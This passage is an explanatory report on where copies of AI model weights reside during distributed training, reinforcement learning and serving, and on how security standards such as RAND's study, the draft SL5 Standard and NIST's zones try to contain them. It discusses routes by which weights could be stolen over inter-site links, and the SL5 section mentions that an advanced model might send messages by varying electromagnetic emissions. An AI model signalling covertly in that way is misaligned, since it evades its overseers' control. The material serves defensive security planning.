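Epoch AI worked out how far the same approach could go. Its hypothetical design connects 23 datacenters with a 4,800-kilometre ring of fiber. The datacenters would be near gas power plants with spare capacity, between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia, and would use 10 gigawatts in total. They would train a model with 72 trillion weights, and each would have a copy of it.

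A run of 100 days with about 1.8 million training steps leaves roughly 5 seconds per step. Epoch AI allows another 5 percent, or 250 milliseconds, per step for combining the gradients. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to go around the ring. The gradients take up about 144 terabytes at two bytes each, so neighbouring sites need links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. With those links, combining the gradients takes about 220 milliseconds. The network would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1 percent to the cost of building the datacenters.

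The design shows that distance is not a serious obstacle. However, someone could steal the whole model from any of 23 places, and the links between them could carry the 144 terabytes of weights as quickly as they carry the gradients. At that speed, the one-terabyte model would cross in just over a millisecond. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get enough power, because more sites mean more permits, more points of failure and more complicated engineering. A future training method might also need more communication than the links between distant sites can carry.

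### Training with less communication

All the runs above combine gradients at every step. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, lets each site work alone for many steps. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the original method and two successors. The original works like this:

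1. Every site starts with the same complete set of weights.
2. Each site trains on its own data for H steps (H here is a number of steps, not a width) and changes its weights without consulting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared starting weights.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second optimizer uses the average to update the starting weights, and every site continues from the result.

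Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at another. It fell by 0.10 and 0.04, an average of 0.07, so simple averaging would set it to 0.93. DiLoCo's second optimizer also takes into account the direction of changes in earlier rounds, and it produced much better models than simple averaging.

The sites communicate once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. But they still exchange data for the whole model at once, so the link has to be fast or the chips have to wait. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and combines different fragments at different steps while training continues.

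Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) also removes the need for the sites to keep pace with one another. A central program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and keeps its own complete set of weights. It collects a fragment of the weights from whichever sites are ready, combines the versions it receives and sends the result back. In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments and the syncer updated each one every 24 steps. A site that fell behind or failed did not hold up the others.

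*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports a simulation of eight datacenters in which conventional data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84. Douillard's team also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could. In another simulation, with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could continue on fewer chips after a failure. Models trained with the two methods had about the same test scores.

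These models are small compared with those that have a trillion weights or more. Li and colleagues left such methods out of their study because the methods change the results of training, but plan to consider them once they are ready for production. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the method did better relative to conventional training as models grew, but the largest model in their paper had 9 billion weights.

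Each site in all three versions of DiLoCo normally holds a full set of weights, so reducing communication does not reduce the number of copies. An eight-site Decoupled DiLoCo run has at least nine sets, including the syncer's, and each site also copies its weights into its servers' ordinary memory after every step. Projects whose participants don't trust one another have to change this arrangement if they want to keep the weights from the participants.

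The sets of weights are also not quite replicas, because each site learns from different data between exchanges. In the streaming and decoupled versions, the sites may never all have the same weights at the same time during training. If a developer needs to name one set as "the model", the syncer's is the best candidate, but a thief could run any of them.

The slower links between datacenters don't stop the weights from leaving a site either. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer pulls fragments of the weights themselves from each site, so someone who could read one site's traffic for 24 steps would see every fragment. The fragments would come from slightly different moments, but the sites already train with such mixtures. A cap on outgoing data that prevented this would also block the training traffic. Shutting down one datacenter, or even most of them, doesn't end the run, because the syncer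 can continue with a single working site.

### New weights every few minutes

In reinforcement learning, which developers typically use after the main training run, a model learns from its own attempts. It tries to solve a maths problem or write a program, another program scores the result, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Inference servers produce the attempts, known as rollouts, while a separate group of chips does the training. The developer has to keep sending updated weights to the inference servers, so the model is copied many times before it is finished.

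If both groups of chips are in one datacenter, they can transfer all the weights. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that a new transfer method cut the time to update Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, from 53 seconds to 7.2. The new method needs an extra 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory for each training process to hold weights in the form the inference servers use.

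Transfer methods also differ in which machines handle the whole model. In the standard method, the trainer assembles each matrix and one of its processes broadcasts the full weights to every inference process. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used inference program, describes an alternative in which all the training processes take part and each inference process receives only the shard it needs. This is meant to speed up the transfer, but it also means a compromised inference chip no longer receives all the other chips' weights.

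Sending all the weights takes much longer between regions. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) mentions an earlier run with a 32-billion-weight model, in which each 62-gigabyte update took 14 minutes on average. Miahi and Belilovsky found that almost all of this data is unnecessary, because about 99 percent of the weights that an inference server uses stay exactly the same from one step to the next.

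This happens because the trainer stores weights precisely but rounds them to 16-bit numbers to run the model, and those numbers can represent only certain values. A weight has to change by more than about 1/256 of its size to reach the next value, which is about 0.002 for a weight of 0.5. Reinforcement learning typically moves a weight by around 0.000003 per step, so several hundred steps in the same direction may pass before the 16-bit value changes. The trainer keeps the small changes and sends a weight's new value once the 16-bit value changes.

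For a model with 7 billion weights, this reduced an update from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes, and the inference servers could still reconstruct the trainer's 16-bit weights exactly. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports similar reductions, by factors of 60 to 101 after compression. Miahi and Belilovsky also applied the idea to DiLoCo-style training between sites, where it reduced traffic by a further factor of more than 17 in their largest test.

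Companies already use such updates for very large models. Fireworks AI, which sells this service, gives figures in *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* for a model whose full checkpoint is 1,024 gibibytes. The average update was 20.3 gibibytes, about 2 percent of that. Over 50 steps, the method sent about 94 percent less data than sending a full copy each time would have, which is consistent with sending two full copies and 48 small updates.

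Fireworks AI used the system for Composer 2, a programming model from Cursor. The model's rollouts ran in three and sometimes four clusters around the world, which received new weights every five to ten minutes. At that pace, with updates of 20.3 gibibytes, each cluster would receive roughly 3 to 6 tebibytes per day, several times the size of the model.

Fireworks AI describes a routine in which the trainer first publishes a full copy of the weights, then a series of small updates, each relative to the previous version. The trainer signals when an update is ready, and the inference servers load it and resume producing rollouts. The inference clusters need no direct connection to the trainer because they fetch the files from shared storage and rebuild the weights themselves.

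Every cluster that does this holds a complete set of the weights, possibly in another company's datacenter. This would break the SL5 Standard's rule that the most sensitive weights stay inside one facility. The shared storage is just as sensitive as the clusters, since it holds the full copy and all the updates. A single update contains only a small part of the weights and is of little use alone. But someone who had stolen one full copy could apply the later updates to it and have each new version of the model within minutes of the developer's own servers receiving it.

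## Serving one model from many machines and providers

To serve a model, its developer copies the weights to the machines that will answer users. In large services, two groups of chips usually work on each answer. One group processes the prompt (prefill), and the other generates the reply (decode). Each group holds a complete set of the weights, so a single answer comes from two running copies of the model.

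### The path of one request

Engineers separate the two jobs because they strain different parts of a chip. During prefill, all the tokens of the prompt are already known, so a chip can process them together and is limited by how fast it calculates. During decode, it produces one token at a time and has to fetch weights and stored keys and values from memory for each one, so the speed of the memory is the limit. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) lists three systems that work this way: Mooncake, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, NVIDIA's Dynamo, and DeepSeek's own system. A typical request goes through these steps:

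1. A gateway receives the user's message, and a router picks a prefill group and a decode group for it. As *ELDR* (2026) explains, this choice also determines where the key-value cache will go.
2. The prefill group runs the whole prompt through the layers and stores each token's keys and values.
3. The cache crosses the network to the decode group. Mooncake sends each layer's part as soon as it is ready, which hides most of the delay. One connector for vLLM fetches the cache only after prefill has finished, so the user waits for the entire transfer before seeing a word.
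4. The decode group writes the answer token by token and adds to the cache as it goes. In a mixture of experts, each token's vector also travels to the chips with the chosen experts and back, layer after layer.
5. The gateway passes the tokens on to the user.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that divides the work further, with a separate stage for processing images, so that the operator can add machines for images, prompts or answers independently. According to *RAPID-Serve* (2026), separating the stages can be counterproductive with only a few servers, and it helps less with small models and requests with long answers.

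### From 352 chips to eight

Deployments of DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, have used hundreds of chips. *ExpertPlex* (2026) cites one with 32 chips for prefill and 320 for decode, and another with 176 chips in total. Kimi K2 has run on 128 NVIDIA H200 chips. If DeepSeek-V3's 685 billion weights took up one byte each and were spread evenly across each group of chips in the first deployment, each prefill chip would hold about 21 gigabytes and each decode chip about 2. The real shares are larger because chips keep their own copies of some weights.

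The decode group is so much larger because of the experts. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) explains that chips spend much of their time in decode reading expert weights from memory. With more chips, each has fewer experts to read and more room for the cache. In prefill, spreading the experts thinly can hurt performance, because the chips with the most popular experts may be overloaded while the others sit idle. NVIDIA's *Example Workload* follows this pattern for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, spreading the experts over 4 chips for prefill and 64 for decode.

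A current system can be much smaller. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* includes a benchmark setup, with software from September 2026, that runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on eight of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Two pairs of chips process prompts and the other four chips generate answers. Each pair holds a complete set of weights, as does the group of four, so each chip in a pair holds about half of the model. V4.1 Flash is one of DeepSeek's smaller models and stores many weights in four bits, but comparing it with DeepSeek-V3 still shows that one chip's share can range from under 1 percent of a model to half of it.

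### What the cache contains

The cache that moves between the groups stores what a running copy has computed about one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin discuss an experiment in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude wrote any of the new line, its activations already represented the word "rabbit", and this representation then steered the line towards that ending. The attention steps carried the plan forward through stored keys and values. A transcript of the conversation at that point would not have contained "rabbit".

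Only the model that computed the keys and values can use them, and a different model has to process the transcript from the beginning. A stolen cache is mainly a danger to users. The same text run through the same weights gives almost exactly the same cache, so someone with the weights could in principle reconstruct the text from the cache. Anyone can get the weights of an openly released model, so operators of such models should protect the cache as carefully as the conversation.

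If operators keep the cache between messages, the prefill group can reuse the earlier keys and values and process only the new tokens when the user sends another message. NVIDIA's reference design can move the cache from the chips to ordinary memory, solid-state drives or networked storage. Parts of a conversation may therefore remain on a disk after the answer is complete, stored as keys and values that a search for readable text would miss.

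A conversation may also move between decode groups from one turn to the next. Mooncake and DeepSeek choose a group for each turn based on how busy the groups are, and send it the full cache every time. An operator can instead keep each conversation on one decode group, but other users' data may push the cache out of that group's memory between turns. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* reports that this happened in 7.6 percent of turns in a modelled replay.

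### Sending the cache to another datacenter

Until recently, prefill and decode had to be in the same datacenter because the cache was too large to send any farther. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calculates how fast a group of chips produces cache by dividing the size of a prompt's cache by the time it takes to read the prompt. For MiniMax-M2.5, a model with 229 billion weights and conventional attention, eight H200 chips reading prompts of 32,000 tokens produced about 60 gigabits per second. At that rate, a prefill cluster of 512 chips would need an outgoing connection of 3.8 terabits per second.

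Newer hybrid models produce much less. Most of their attention layers keep a fixed amount of data however long the text is, and only the remaining layers, often one in four to one in eight, store keys and values for every token. The researchers measured an internal hybrid model with a trillion weights:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Cache size | Time to read the prompt | Rate of cache production |
|---|---|---|---|
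| 1,000 | 191 MiB | 0.44 s | 3.61 Gbit/s |
| 8,000 | 309 MiB | 0.72 s | 3.59 Gbit/s |
| 32,000 | 701 MiB | 1.84 s | 3.19 Gbit/s |
| 128,000 | 2,316 MiB | 7.40 s | 2.62 Gbit/s |

Long prompts produce less cache per second because reading time grows faster than the cache's size. They also gain the most from fast chips. The researchers therefore propose sending only long prompts to a remote cluster and reading short ones locally.

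Their case study has 32 H200 chips in one cluster and 64 slower H20 chips in another, connected by a link of about 100 gigabits per second. Prompts with more than about 19,400 new tokens, roughly half of all requests, go to the H200 cluster. That cluster sends an average of 13 gigabits per second over the link. The researchers estimate that this arrangement handles 54 percent more requests than 96 H20 chips in one cluster, or about 15 percent more for the same money. The estimates come from a mathematical model based on measured speeds. It assumes that requests arrive evenly, but the researchers name bursts of traffic as a main difficulty, so a real service might gain less.

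The study uses twelve copies of the model, each on eight chips, with four copies in the remote cluster and eight in the local one. The remote cluster only reads prompts, but it needs the whole model to do so. A developer who wants to keep the weights in one facility therefore can't treat such a site as a lesser risk. At 13 gigabits per second, the link could carry the one-terabyte model in about ten minutes, so a limit on outgoing data that is high enough for the cache would also let someone steal the weights.

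### Claude on other companies' machines

Developers of closed models also place complete sets of weights with other companies. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic offers Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each family of chips needs its own version of the software that does the calculations.

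Amazon's cloud division, AWS, operates the machines behind Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps each developer's models in a separate account that developers can't access. Anthropic therefore can't log in to the account that runs Claude on Bedrock, and it depends on AWS to replace or remove the weights.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes "zero operator access" to inputs and outputs, with exceptions for particular models. AWS's *Data retention* describes one exception, which covers models whose developers let AWS offer them only if people review how customers use them. AWS does this review itself and the developer doesn't see the text, so the developer hands over part of the monitoring as well as the weights.

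The weights have to be in the memory of machines that AWS administers, so their secrecy depends on AWS's internal controls as well as the developer's. A promise to keep operators away from customers' text doesn't cover the weights. A developer who wants more than a contractual assurance would need technical evidence, such as attestation, of what software those machines run.

### Same weights, different answers

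Copies of the same weights don't always behave alike. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse. InfoQ (2025) reports that one of them affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. Another was a hidden bug in the compiler that translates code into instructions for Google's TPUs. It disrupted a step that quickly shortlists the most probable next tokens, and affected requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), adds that one of the faults also affected Opus 3.

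Some users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened its models to save computing power. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load and blamed the bugs alone (quoted in Willison 2025). Willison, a programmer, commented that he hadn't appreciated how much complexity the mix of platforms added. Anthropic holds the versions for different chips to what it calls "strict equivalence standards", but these did not prevent the bugs.

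The compiler bug shows that servers with identical weights can behave differently, because the software can pick the wrong token even when the weights produce the right probabilities. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its weights plus its architecture, and under that definition the faulty and sound servers ran the same model. A thief who copied the weights from a faulty server would have obtained an undamaged Claude. But the bug still affected customers, who had paid for good answers.

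Outsiders can look for such differences by comparing outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the comparison as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy, then calculates whether the same probabilities could plausibly have produced both sets of answers. Suppose each is asked 100 times to choose heads or tails, and the reference chooses heads 50 times. If the service chooses heads 70 times, the two almost certainly differ, because chance alone would produce such a gap in fewer than one comparison in 100. If it chooses heads 55 times, that is only weak evidence of a difference. To compare variants of the test on realistic text, the researchers collected a million answers from five models, including versions that had less precise weights, had hidden watermarks or were served by other companies.

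*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The researchers compared three of these services with the official ones on four sets of questions, covering eight model configurations. On one service, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini produced outputs that differed detectably from the official ones on a mathematics test and a science test. A second method, which identifies a model from features of its answers, gave broadly similar results.

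The researchers set the threshold at 5 percent, so about one in 20 tests of an honest service would flag it by chance. A clear difference doesn't identify the cause, which could be a cheaper model, less precise weights or a bug like Anthropic's. Passing doesn't certify a service either, since the test covers only the prompts that the tester tried. A small sample could easily miss a fault that affects only a few machines. Someone who has the weights can run a stricter check by repeating the calculation with the same random seed, but customers of closed models don't have the weights.

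These differences matter most for safety testing. A developer might test a model in 16-bit precision on one kind of chip and sell a 4-bit version on another. The developer would then need some evidence that the test results also hold for the second deployment.

### Model, machine or conversation

The same facts about servers make it hard to say what a user is talking to. Chalmers considers four main candidates. The table applies them to a three-turn conversation served by machines in New York, Texas and California.

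| Candidate | How many take part in this conversation? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as an abstract pattern | One, shared with every other user | It doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies greatly between conversations |
| The hardware instance | Three | None lasts through the conversation, and each serves strangers at the same time |
| The virtual instance, meaning one model running in one conversation on whatever hardware | One | A new one begins if the service switches to another model |
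| The thread | One, even if the service switches models | It may consist of very different parts |

Chalmers prefers the thread, which is a series of instances that each succeed the one before. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definition, under which an instance succeeds an earlier one if the system sends it the earlier one's conversation history to continue from. In the example, the Texas instance succeeds the New York one and the California instance succeeds the Texas one, so there is one thread. Chalmers assumes that one instance handles each turn, which is no longer true when separate groups of chips process the prompt and generate the answer. The three turns could then involve six groups. The definition is easy to adapt, though, because the group that generates the answer also receives the history, as the cache.

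The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks there is no lasting conversation partner. He compares a chatbot to a clinic where patients see a different doctor at each visit. Detailed notes help the next doctor but don't make the two doctors one person, and he argues that a chatbot's only continuity is likewise a written record. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that two doctors have different memories and habits, whereas two running copies of the same model are functional duplicates. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, the patient would have much less reason to see a break in continuity.

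Beckmann and Butlin add that more than the transcript connects one turn to the next, because the cache can carry plans such as the "rabbit" rhyme. They say that when a conversation changes servers, the new server usually rebuilds the cache from the transcript, and they argue that the same model would rebuild nearly the same internal states. Systems such as Mooncake send the cache itself, which strengthens this argument. Birch's comparison therefore works poorly for a conversation that moves between intact copies of one model.

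A service may switch models in the middle of a conversation, for instance by sending easy questions to a smaller model. The new model can't use the old cache and may form different plans from the same transcript. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation involves two successive minds, if it involves minds at all, and for this reason they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. Keeling and Street concede that the argument from duplicates fails here. They locate the chatbot's character in the exchange between the user and the software, so it can survive a change of model.

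Congdon objects to the idea of a thread itself. A service could in principle alternate between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token, and he expects, though he hasn't tried it, that the answer would still make sense. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. Chalmers's definition would still count the whole answer as one thread, because each model receives the history from the other, but the thread would then be little more than a shared transcript. A service can also send the same transcript to two machines at once, for example when a user asks for two versions of an answer, and both machines would then be successors of the one before.

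## Where security standards draw the boundary around the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of systems with controlled access and monitoring. Each extra system adds administrators, software faults and credentials that an attacker could exploit. The study also recommends hardening the interfaces to the model so that nobody can use them to extract the weights.

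This advice assumes that the developer knows where all the weights are and controls the machines that hold them. It also assumes that the data passing through the interfaces is much smaller than the weights. Both assumptions hold for a finished model that answers questions from one datacenter, where text goes in and text comes out. The first fails when the model is served from another company's cloud, and the second fails when training spans several sites, because the link between sites repeatedly carries as much data as the model itself.

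The advice to keep "few copies" limits the number of places and people that a developer has to trust, so it can't mean few complete sets either. The 512 chips in the earlier example held eight sets, but all eight were in one datacenter under one group of administrators. Two datacenters with one set each would be harder to protect.

### A network within a network

The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, turns this kind of advice into a building plan. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI laboratories, government specialists and datacenter operators. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but this does not imply that they endorse the text.

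The draft is meant to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. It is written for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a laboratory would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the draft doesn't have to preserve a public service and forbids all connections to outside networks.

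The strictest rules apply to "covered models", those that pass capability thresholds set by the developer, so the developer decides which weights fall inside the boundary. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained, so a developer who waits for test results before deciding may already have copies of the weights at several sites.

The plan has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, can extend over several datacenters and offices, joined by encrypted links. Inside it are one or more Weight Enclaves, isolated networks that hold the weights of covered models and every system with direct access to them. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings all take place in an enclave. A researcher in a San Francisco office who wants the model to plan and run an experiment would work roughly like this:

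1. Any new code that has to touch the weights goes through testing, and the laboratory signs it cryptographically. Enclaves don't allow interactive coding, so the researcher can't simply log in and try things.
2. The signed code enters the enclave and runs the model there.
3. Systems in the enclave can shorten the model's output, for example by removing its written reasoning, before the output crosses the boundary.
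4. If the model has written an experiment, confined machines in the outer network run it, outside the enclave.
5. The results reach the office over an encrypted link.

The researcher never has direct access to the weights. Sensitive operations on them require two authorised people, at least one of whom must be a "custodian" with the highest of five clearance levels.

All the hardware of the SL5 Network must be in windowless "Red Zones", built to an adapted version of the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Two people with custodian clearance must be present at all times, and anyone without that clearance needs an escort. Racks that process covered models need metal shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Without this shielding, a state could learn secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and an advanced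 model might be able to send messages by varying those emissions.

### One enclave, one facility

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a set of additions to SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The control that matters most for a divided model is SC-7(21), on isolating parts of a system. Under the draft's version, each Weight Enclave must be in a single physical facility. A laboratory may have enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly by network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives carried by a guarded courier.

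The draft leaves each organisation to set the limit according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and lists the exact thresholds among its open questions. Any limit low enough to hold back the weights would also hold back most of the inter-site traffic described in earlier sections.

| Practice | What has to cross between sites | Under SC-7(21) |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism between distant datacenters | Gradients for the whole model at every step | Not possible over a network |
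| Decoupled DiLoCo | Fragments of the weights, every few steps | Not possible over a network |
| Pipeline with half of the layers at each site | Activations and their gradients | Not possible over a network |
| Reinforcement learning with remote inference clusters | New weights every few minutes | Only by courier, so far less often |
| Reading long prompts at a remote site | Key-value cache, 13 gigabits per second in Moonshot AI's case study | Not possible over a network |
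| Copying a finished model to a second site | The full weights, once | Possible by courier |

The control covers both sites in the pipeline, even though neither holds a complete set of weights. It applies to every system with direct access to the weights and makes no exception for a system that holds only some of them.

There is a good reason not to make one. Suppose each training step processes 40 texts of 8,192 tokens and represents each token as a vector of 8,192 numbers. The first site then sends about 5.4 gigabytes of activations per step, and after fewer than 200 steps it has sent more data than the one-terabyte model contains. A link between the sites that can carry this traffic can also carry the model's layers, so an intruder could use it to bring the two halves together.

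The control's meaning is less clear for runs like Meta's, which span neighbouring buildings. The draft requires hardened, alarmed conduits for enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, and mentions connections between buildings as part of this requirement, which suggests that a large campus might count as one facility. Thiergart and colleagues also list as an open question whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Allowing an enclave to span a campus would remove much of the conflict for a developer with enough power on one site, but would not help Microsoft connect its datacenters in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

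### Training by courier

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the control may make training across sites infeasible or require very different methods. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

A courier who delivers one terabyte per day matches a connection of only about 93 megabits per second, but a daily case of drives holding 100 terabytes would match 9.3 gigabits per second, eleven times the bandwidth that Decoupled DiLoCo needed in the simulation of eight datacenters. The amount of data is therefore not the main difficulty.

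The difficulty with using a courier is the delay. A link of 400 terabits per second, a fraction of the capacity in Epoch AI's design for 23 datacenters, would carry the one-terabyte model in 0.02 seconds. A courier takes hours at best, and both ends also have to copy and check the drives. With daily deliveries, each site would train alone for about 18,000 steps, at the pace of Epoch AI's design, before receiving any updates from the others. The sites in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments combined each fragment of the weights 750 times as often.

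Reinforcement learning might work better, which is presumably why the draft uses it as the example. The inference clusters mainly need a recent version of the model to produce attempts, and the attempts are text, which takes up little space. But a daily delivery is 144 to 288 times less frequent than the updates to Composer 2's clusters, and the trainer would be learning from attempts by a model up to a day out of date. Frequent updates are also small and quick to transfer, and daily ones would lose much of that advantage because more weights change in a day than in a few minutes.

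None of this matters much for a finished model. A laboratory that releases a new version every few months loses almost nothing by sending the weights to a second enclave on a drive. The control therefore lets a laboratory run a model in many places but makes it very hard to train one that way.

### Whether an encrypted link could be safe enough

The alternative to a courier is to encrypt the traffic and send it over fiber. Thiergart and colleagues already accept this for everything outside the enclaves. Each link between facilities in the SL5 Network needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers and each validated to a US government standard. If one supplier's device has a hidden flaw, the other should still protect the data.

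The case for allowing enclaves to use such encrypted links is stronger than the draft's rule suggests. Governments send secrets over encrypted networks every day, and the draft mentions that government contractors can get devices certified to a higher standard than the one it requires. The SL5 Network already carries secret research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, and a state that could break the encryption would get that material anyway. The courier's drive also relies on encryption to protect its contents if someone steals it.

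But theft from a drive is easier to detect than theft from a fiber. A thief has to get hold of a drive to copy it, and the guards may notice. A spy can tap a cable somewhere along a thousand kilometres, record the traffic unnoticed, and try to decrypt it years later. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, says adversaries are already collecting data this way (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

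Weights are a somewhat less attractive target for this than diplomatic cables, because a model loses much of its value once better ones appear. But a model that can help build a dangerous weapon today could still help a thief build one in five years.

Recent events have also made encryption look less certain. On 2 December 2026, three US cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in use. The three bodies said the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist future quantum computers.

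Some of the post-quantum standards are based on mathematical structures called lattices. Days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical results on attacking lattice-based encryption. It said they had no practical consequences for today's systems but reduced its long-term confidence in structured lattices. It isn't known whether the official warning referred to this work, and Matishak and Martin note that the NSA's guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. Anyone planning a link between datacenters now has to choose an encryption method that will be used for many years, while AI is changing what attackers can break.

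Using devices from two suppliers protects against a mistake in one company's hardware or software, according to the draft, but if both devices use the same mathematical method, a breakthrough against that method defeats both. Using two different methods in series would be safer.

Even perfect encryption only keeps out people who tap the line. An intruder who has taken over a machine in one enclave could send the weights through the link as ordinary traffic, and the devices would encrypt them as usual. The receiving enclave should be equally secure, but the intruder would then need to find a way out of only one of the two. The best argument for a low limit on outgoing data seems to be that it also protects against this intruder, whether or not the encryption holds.

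Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance connections can be made secure enough against states, "even with multiple validated inline encryptors in series", and invite security analyses. If not, they want ideas for training by physical transfer. They also say that new evidence may change the requirements.

### A datacenter that only answers questions

A developer can avoid the conflict by limiting what the most secure facility does. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that run trained models, while training happens at other sites. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which physically allow traffic in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can reverse the flow.

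A diode on an incoming line lets prompts in and stops an intruder from sending anything back along it. But answers have to leave the system, and a diode on the outgoing line would let pieces of the weights through too. The design therefore also has to limit what the parts of the system may send each other. It does this with protocols that engineers check by formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component follows its specification in every possible case. Such proofs are practical only for simple components, which is partly why the design includes as few features as possible.

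RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 but now concludes that SL5 datacenters can be built with proven technology. The two judgements are compatible because the 2026 design gives up most of what makes a commercial AI service convenient, including open connectivity, frequent software changes and easy physical access. RAND recommends these datacenters for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. It calls for detailed design and prototyping next, so the claim that the facilities can be built today is still an engineering judgement without a working example.

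The SL5 Standard is less optimistic about hardware. Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips lack some of the security features they require, and warn that chip makers need years to add them. A laboratory that followed RAND's design would also have to protect the weights wherever it trained them, because someone could copy them from the training cluster before they reached the inference datacenter.

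### NIST's four zones

NIST divides an AI datacenter by function. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft adapts an earlier four-zone NIST model of scientific supercomputers. The draft describes what each zone does, so readers can infer where the weights would be.

| Zone | Main work | Where weights come in |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Trains and runs models | In chip memory while a model trains or answers |
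| Data storage | Keeps training data, checkpoints and finished models | As saved files |
| Access | Receives requests through a gateway and moves data in and out | On their way through, when the site imports or shares a model |
| Management | Configures machines, keeps logs and looks for signs of attack | Normally nowhere, but its administrators control machines that hold them |

A Weight Enclave would cut across these zones. It would contain the chips that run a covered model and the storage that holds its checkpoints, while other chips and storage could stay outside. Engineers can use the zones to see what protection each kind of machine needs, but the zones don't separate machines that can read the weights from those that can't, as an enclave is meant to.

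Training across sites fits awkwardly into this division into zones. The computing zone's fast networks connect chips within a datacenter, while outside connections belong to the access zone. A link that carries gradients to another city fits both descriptions. If engineers treat it as part of the computing zone, the zone extends over two sites and the cable between them. If they treat it as outside traffic, the gateway has to let through a stream of data as large as the model. Guo and Tomlinson mention limiting the rate of traffic through gateways as an option for some high-security datacenters.

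The draft also covers a risk that the SL5 Standard largely avoids by isolating machines. Many datacenters rent the same hardware to several customers, each in a virtual machine that is supposed to be sealed off from the others. Guo and Tomlinson warn of breakout attacks, in which one customer escapes their virtual machine and reaches the underlying server or neighbouring memory. If a model is split across machines, that memory could contain one of its shards. Guo and Tomlinson also mention side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or power use.

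NIST limited the draft to the computing environment. Separate work covers buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff. These are mostly the areas the SL5 Standard concentrates on, so the two documents are mostly complementary. The NIST draft is at an early stage. It analyses threats and gives basic recommendations as a foundation for later guidelines, and it was open for public comment until 25 September 2026.

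### When one company owns the weights and another owns the machines

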